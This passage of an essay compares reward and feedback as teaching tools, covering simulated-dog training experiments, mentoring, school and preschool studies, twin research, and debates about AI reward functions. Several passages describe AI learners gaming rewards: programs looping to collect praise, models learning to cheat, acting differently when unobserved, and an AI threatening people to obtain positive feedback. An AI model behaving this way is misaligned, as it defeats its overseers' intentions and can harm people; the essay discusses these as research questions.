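The dog is back where it started and has gained 1.0. Going straight home takes four steps and earns 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1, or 2.5. Walking the loop once and then going home earns 3.5. If nothing limits the number of steps and the dog cares enough about later rewards, it does best by never going in. The same fault sent the simulated cyclist round in circles.

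A dog that treats the feedback as messages has no such problem. It starts with a range of possible routes that the teacher might have in mind, and after each response it updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule:

P(route | feedback) ∝ P(feedback | route) · P(route)

Praise for the first step makes routes that include that step more likely, and a scolding in the garden makes routes through the garden less likely. The dog then follows the steps in the most likely routes. This dog treats praise as evidence rather than something to collect, so it gains nothing by earning the same praise twice.

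In the first experiment, 36 of 39 adults gave feedback that contained at least one profitable loop. The researchers also asked which mixtures of scolding and praise a dog would prefer to no feedback, and counted the longer loops only if the person's own answers made them worthwhile, so these weren't simply arithmetical slips. People's feedback for the six steps above totaled +1.20 on average.

Sixteen of the 39 people also gave too much reward for partial progress by mostly rewarding any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, so their dogs could accumulate reward by pacing back and forth. The results were much the same when another 80 people used a scale with only physical rewards and punishments, or only praise and scolding.

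Teachers cut back the rewards only slowly as a simulated dog improved. After the dog had performed perfectly for two days of training, the six-step loop still earned an average of +0.67. After seven perfect days, the loop earned +0.19, which was no longer clearly above zero, although teachers were still rewarding the steps along the way.

Ho and colleagues then had 540 people train programs that really learned from the feedback. Some programs interpreted the feedback as messages, and others maximised it. People taught the first kind the whole task. The second kind learned to stay on the path but often kept collecting praise instead of going into the house. People didn't lower the rewards that these programs were exploiting. In one of the three versions, the learner was a simulated four-year-old called Alex, who had to reach the bathroom without crossing a white carpet, and the pattern was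 the same.

No real children were taught in these experiments, so the results show what adults expect of a learner, not how children learn. They do suggest why praise and prizes have different effects. Ho and colleagues point to earlier research in which positive feedback raised people's interest when they took it as information about their competence, and lowered their interest when they took it as an attempt to control them. Adults may mean a certificate as a compliment, but a child promised one in advance can reasonably see it as something given in exchange for doing the task.

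Punishments may also work partly as messages. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment that sends a clear message to be as effective as a harmful one. If that expectation is right, the experimenter who said he would be annoyed told the child as much about what he wanted as the one who threatened to leave forever, and gave the child less of an excuse for obeying.

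### From children to trained models

Certificates made children care less about drawing, but the experiments don't support the conclusion that rewarding a model for honesty will make it care less about honesty.

Children can lose interest in an activity after a reward only if they were interested in it beforehand. The simulated dogs had no motives apart from their teachers' feedback, and most agents in mazes also start with no motives of their own. A language model is a harder case because it has already learned ways of behaving from its training text before anyone rewards it.

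The usual learning rules also don't predict the effect. Suppose a learner compares each reward with the reward it expects, then moves its expectation halfway towards the reward it got. When rewards of 1 begin, the differences are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, which add up to at most 2. If the rewards stop after a long time, the differences are −1, −0.5, −0.25 and so on, which add up to −2. If each unit of difference changes the learner's behaviour by the same amount, the learner ends up where it began. But the children who had drawn for certificates ended up drawing less than the children who had never had any. A learner with an accurate internal reward model should do better than either and keep going after the rewards stop.

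Many models also stop learning before people use them, so they can't lose interest day by day as a child at free play can. They may still behave differently if a prompt suggests that nobody is grading them.

Something like overjustification could still occur in language models, for a different reason. Their training text includes many accounts of people who do things only for money, and Jose and Stastny found that a prompt describing cheating as acceptable limited the wider damage when a model learned to cheat. How trainers present a reward can therefore affect what a model learns from it. To test for overjustification directly, researchers could follow the drawing experiment. They would pick an activity that a model already tends to choose, reward copies of the model for doing it, and tell only some of those copies about the reward beforehand. They would then count how often each copy, and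 an unrewarded one, still chose the activity when no reward was offered.

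## Schools, mentors and twins: evidence from outside the laboratory

The experiments with pens and toys changed children's situations for only a few minutes. Some field studies have changed children's surroundings for months or years and then measured how the children treated other people. Several found lasting effects, which are hard to reconcile with research on twins and adopted children suggesting that the family home has little influence on adult personality.

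### A mentor for a year

*The Formation of Prosociality* (Kosse, Deckers and colleagues, 2018) studied a German mentoring programme called Balu und Du ("Baloo and You"). Volunteers, mostly university students, spend an afternoon a week with a primary-school child, cooking, visiting a zoo or just talking. The researchers recruited 590 families in Bonn and Cologne that had a low income, little schooling or a single parent, and offered mentors to 212 of them, chosen at random. About three-quarters of those children got a mentor, and they met 23 times on average, for about 92 hours in all.

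The researchers then scored each child's prosociality, meaning the tendency to share, to trust and to consider others. They combined three measures: how many tokens the child gave to unseen children in games where tokens bought toys, how far the child said other people could be trusted, and the mother's rating of how considerate the child was. At the end of the year, children who had been offered a mentor scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the control group. Two years later they still scored 0.22 higher. A difference of 0.27 means that a random child from the mentoring group would outscore one from the control group about 58 percent of the time. The effect was modest, but it closed the gap between these children and those from better-off families.

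The difference was clearest in the sharing games and unreliable in the mothers' ratings. This is somewhat reassuring, because the mothers knew whether their child had been mentored, while the interviewers who ran the games did not. The children were also dealing with strangers, long after the mentoring ended, so their generosity looks more like a value than compliance.

Kosse and colleagues attribute about 40 percent of the programme's effect to contact with an adult more prosocial than the child's mother, and another 20 percent to more time spent on activities such as conversation and games. They did not assign kinder mentors to some children and less kind ones to others, so this split depends on assumptions about factors they couldn't measure. Mentors and mothers hardly differed in patience or willingness to take risks, and the programme did not change either trait in the children, which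 is a better clue to how it worked. Children whose mothers scored low on prosociality gained the most. Both patterns would be expected if the children were imitating their mentors.

But a mentor also responds to what a child does. Kosse and colleagues describe shared activities as a source of "social reinforcement and feedback". The mentors presumably smiled at the children, thanked them and sometimes disapproved, although nobody gave the children prizes for being kind. The experiment therefore changed the children's company and their social rewards at the same time.

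CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that reviews social programmes, rates the effect after two years as small. It also reports that children assigned a mentor were later 10 percentage points more likely to attend Germany's highest school track, but this doesn't show whether they were still more generous.

### Poor classmates in rich schools

In 2007 the government of Delhi began requiring private schools on cheaply leased public land to reserve a fifth of their new places for poor children. The schools couldn't charge these children fees or teach them in separate classes. Rao (2019), in *Familiarity Does Not Breed Contempt*, used the change to study more than 2,300 rich pupils at 17 elite schools.

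The rule covered only new admissions, so in most of the schools only the younger grades had poor pupils. Because younger children might differ from older ones anyway, Rao compared the gap between grades in these schools with the gap between the same grades in schools that were exempt or had complied a year late.

| Measure | Effect of having poor classmates |
|---|---|
| Volunteering for a charity at weekends | up 13 percentage points, from 24 percent |
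| Money shared with an unknown poor child | up 44 percent |
| Money shared with an unknown rich child | up 24 percent |
| Picking a slower rich team-mate over a faster poor one | down 12 percentage points |
| Payment wanted for a play date with poor children | down 19 percent |
| English test scores | down 0.17 standard deviations |
| Pupils whose teachers reported them for swearing | up 7 percentage points |

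The third row suggests that the pupils learned more than sympathy for the poor, since they also shared more with other rich children, mostly by splitting the money equally. The last row illustrates that children pick up all sorts of things from their companions.

The team-mate test also shows how a reward and a change of surroundings can reduce the same behaviour in different ways. Pupils chose partners for a relay race after seeing how fast everyone ran. When the prize was 50 rupees, almost a third of them chose a slower rich child over a faster poor one. When it was 500 rupees, about a month's pocket money for the older pupils, only 6 percent did. The larger prize made discrimination more expensive, but there was no sign that it made poor team-mates more welcome. Having poor classmates, however, seems to have changed what rich pupils wanted. Rao estimated that rich pupils disliked having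 a poor team-mate as much as losing 35 rupees, and that having poor classmates reduced this to 2.6 rupees.

Teachers in mixed classes might have talked more about poverty, which could explain some of these results. To check, Rao looked at ten of the schools that formed study groups in alphabetical order of first name. A rich pupil whose name came next to a poor pupil's was much more likely to have a poor study partner, for reasons unrelated to either child's character. Having such a partner accounted for 70 percent of rich pupils' greater willingness to play with poor children, so personal contact mattered regardless of what teachers said.

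Rao tested the pupils while they were still in mixed classes, so the study can't show whether the effects last after the classes end. Only four of the schools were exempt, which makes the comparison between schools less reliable than the one between study partners. The pupils also received social rewards throughout, because a pupil who is friendly to a study partner usually gets some friendliness back.

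### Preschool, paid parents and a lottery

*The Effect of Early Childhood Education on Social Preferences* (Cappelen, List and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to comparing two ways of teaching. Researchers in Chicago Heights, a poor district in Illinois, had randomly assigned three- and four-year-olds to a full-day preschool, a parenting programme or neither. In the parenting programme, parents learned to teach the same material at home and could earn up to $7,000 a year for attending, doing homework and having a child who did well on tests. More than two years after the programmes ended, Cappelen and colleagues asked 302 of the children, then aged six to eight, to divide coins and stickers.

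In one task, a coin flip gave ten stickers to one child and none to another, and the child being tested could move stickers between them. Children who had been to preschool left 33 percent less inequality than the control group. In another task, the child chose between giving two other children two stickers each and giving one of them one sticker and the other six, which is less equal but hands out seven stickers instead of four. Children from the parenting programme accepted 50 percent more inequality than the control group. Neither programme changed how much children kept for themselves.

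The experiment shows that two ways of teaching similar lessons can leave children with different ideas of fairness, and that these ideas can last for years even though nobody set out to teach them. It does not test situations against rewards, because the money went to the parents and was for schoolwork rather than any view about fairness, and preschool teachers also praise and correct children all day. The programmes also differed in who taught the children and whether they spent the day with other children.

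A larger study in Rio de Janeiro found much less. The city used a lottery to fill places in free daycare centres, and Cardim, Carneiro and colleagues (2022), in *Early Education, Preferences, and Decision-Making Abilities*, tested 2,113 applicants nine years later. Winning had no overall effect on patience, attitudes to risk or willingness to give up an advantage over another child. But winners were 5.5 percentage points more likely to refuse to have less than another child, and this difference came mostly from girls. When they were behind, girls who had won would give up 0.26 tokens to take one token away from the other child, compared with 0.13 for girls who had lost. This could reflect either a sense of fairness or envy.

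The lottery was a weak test, though, because many losers found a place later. Winners were only 20 percentage points more likely to ever attend daycare, so comparing winners with losers would show only about a fifth of any effect of attending.

The longest follow-up concerns the Abecedarian Project, one of the oldest randomized trials of early education. In *Early childhood investment impacts social decision-making four decades later*, researchers had its participants play a game in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. Those who had received the early education strongly rejected unequal splits. They rejected even splits that favoured them, which envy can't explain. But early education also improves health and income, so these participants had lived in different circumstances for decades, and their attitude may owe as much to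 those circumstances as to anything they learned as small children.

### How twin studies divide up variation

If a year of mentoring can change a child, growing up in one family rather than another ought to matter a great deal. Twin and adoption studies test this by asking why people in a population differ. The usual model splits the variation in a trait into three shares:

- A, for differences in genes
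- C, for the shared environment, meaning whatever makes children raised in the same home more alike
- E, for everything else, including separate experiences, luck and errors of measurement

Identical twins have practically the same genes, and fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins share their home to the same extent, the correlation between identical twins is A + C, and the correlation between fraternal twins is ½A + C. Solving for the three shares gives

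A = 2 × (identical − fraternal)

C = 2 × fraternal − identical

E = 1 − identical

Suppose identical twins correlate at 0.5 on some trait and fraternal twins at 0.25. Then A is 0.5, C is 0 and E is 0.5. If the correlations were 0.7 and 0.6, A would be 0.2, C would be 0.5 and E would be 0.3.

The first set of figures is close to what researchers find for adult personality. Steven Byrnes, in his review *Heritability*, attributes roughly half of the variation to genes, almost none to the shared environment and half to everything else. Adoption studies also find that adopted children raised together grow up only slightly more alike than strangers. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Myth: Children Raised in Similar Ways Have Similar Personalities*, the personalities of identical twins correlate almost as strongly when they are raised apart as when they are raised together.

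The findings on social and political attitudes are more mixed. Byrnes cites studies in which the shared environment strongly affected which party and religion people identified with, but not how liberal or conservative they were overall. People seem to take their party and religion from the place where they grew up, then find a position within each that suits them. Family also strongly influences whether people go to college, probably because most of them decide while living with their parents.

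Byrnes attributes the difference to what people get to try. By adulthood, nearly everyone has tried being dishonest or vain and found out whether it suits them. But few people discover an obscure hobby unless someone shows it to them. A parent can introduce a child to an option, but the child will stick with it only if they like it. In reinforcement learning terms, upbringing matters most for actions that the learner might otherwise never have tried.

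These shares are easy to misread. If a strong-willed child provokes stricter parenting, and that strictness then affects the child's character, a twin study counts the effect under genes, even though it came through the child's surroundings. Scientific American's *There Is No Nature–Nurture War* also points out that when parents affect each of their children differently, those effects add to E, not C. This leaves room for parents to matter, but Byrnes notes that researchers who measured differences in how parents treated siblings found no clear effect on how the siblings turned out.

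Twin studies can also underestimate C when genes act in combination, because fraternal twins are much less likely to share a combination of genes than a single gene. Adoption studies don't have this problem, and they also usually find a small C.

### Why a small share can hide a large effect

A share of variation depends on how common a cause is as well as how powerful it is. If a fraction p of children grow up with some advantage that raises a trait by d standard deviations, it accounts for a share of the variation of about

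p(1 − p) × d²

Suppose one child in a thousand grows up in surroundings that raise generosity by three standard deviations, enough to make an average child one of the most generous in a school. Those surroundings would account for 0.9 percent of the variation in generosity. If every child grew up in them, or no child did, they would account for none of the variation.

Adoption studies mostly compare ordinary homes within one country, and Byrnes limits the conclusion to the usual range of middle-class child-rearing. It doesn't cover extreme neglect, severe poverty or new ways of raising children. Genes explain most of the variation in height in well-fed populations, for example, but average height can still change. Why Evolution Is True's *How much variation in human behavior is due to variation in our genes?* (2021) notes that the average height of Japanese people rose by three to four inches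 in about thirty years.

The same formula largely reconciles the mentoring result with the twin studies. If half of all children had mentors, an effect of 0.27 standard deviations would account for only about 2 percent of the variation in prosociality. Few twin studies could detect so small a share, though a teacher might still consider the effect worthwhile.

Twin research gives a reason to doubt that the effect will last. Family influence on most traits is larger in childhood than in adulthood, and the mentored children were only about eleven when Kosse and colleagues last measured their prosociality. The Abecedarian result is the main evidence here of an effect that lasts into middle age, and it comes from a trial that provided much more than an afternoon of mentoring a week.

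### Inborn reward or learned values

Byrnes draws a stronger conclusion from the twin evidence, as part of an argument about how to build AI that learns roughly as a brain does. In this account, the brain has one learning process that works out how the world behaves and another that adjusts desires. An inborn reward function guides the second process, making pain bad, food good when one is hungry, and other people's feelings matter. Because the brain never stops adjusting desires, early lessons fade unless something keeps rewarding them. A mouse that has learned to love the smell of cheese will lose interest if the smell stops leading to food. An adult's desires therefore depend mostly on the reward function and the adult's present surroundings. Identical twins raised in different homes have nearly the same reward function, so they end up with similar characters.

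If AI works the same way, Byrnes argues, no training environment could make up for a bad reward function. This is certainly true of a reward that is the same everywhere, as at the fork where every step gave a reward of 1. A good reward function would still not be enough, and Byrnes thinks designers would have to develop it together with the environment.

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, who developed an account of human values called shard theory, argue that a genome can specify a circuit that responds to sugar on the tongue but not one that responds to honesty or family. People learn those concepts after birth, and nothing in the genome fixes which brain cells will represent them. Values about such things must therefore come from simple rewards acting on whatever a person is thinking and doing at the time. On this view, reward shapes what people want, and its effect depends heavily on the circumstances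 in which it arrives.

The twin findings are also consistent with this view. Almost every child experiences hunger and pain and has caregivers and playmates, so children in quite different homes could learn much the same values from them. A twin study can't separate an inborn value from one that nearly everyone learns. Even Byrnes accepts that an identical twin of Nelson Mandela, raised in a remote Amazonian community, would probably have had quite different goals.

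Byrnes answers the argument about genes in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, using compassion as the example. The genome can build crude detectors for human faces and voices. While these detect a real person, another part of the brain learns what people are like and how to recognise their suffering. When nobody is there, that part stops learning but still responds to thoughts, so merely thinking about someone in pain can be unpleasant. The genome can therefore attach a reward to a learned concept without specifying the concept.

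Byrnes imagines a supernatural being who offers a person a small gift in exchange for destroying a distant planet of peaceful aliens. Most people would refuse, even though nobody would find out, because the thought of it is horrible. An AI whose reward depends only on its visible behaviour has no such feeling to stop it. Each time it breaks a rule without getting caught, the reward strengthens the habit, and it may go on to break more serious rules.

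Both sides hold that an inborn reward function starts the process and that experience fills in the detail. They differ mainly over whether continued learning eventually overrides early experience. Byrnes acknowledges that early desires can sometimes lead people to avoid the experiences that would change them. For example, someone who avoids cigarettes for fear of addiction never experiences the reward that could change that preference. Turner has suggested that an AI with good early desires might preserve them in a similar way.

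Byrnes describes a tradeoff for designers. If an AI's desires keep adjusting until they closely match its reward function, it will find and exploit the function's mistakes. For example, an AI rewarded for positive human feedback might threaten people to get it. If its desires stop adjusting too soon, they will depend on accidents of its early training (the agent that ran past the coin would keep doing so), and the AI may not know how to apply them to things it has never encountered.

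Teaching values by arranging situations involves this tradeoff too. In the counting learner, a long memory preserved bad lessons as well as good ones. The compassion circuit partly avoids this problem by learning only when a real person is present, but Byrnes has no general method for deciding which desires an AI should stop adjusting, or when.

An AI that keeps learning after its release will also meet situations its designers never chose. Byrnes sees this as another reason to get the reward function right. If Turner and Pope are right, it is also a reason to establish good desires firmly before the AI leaves training.
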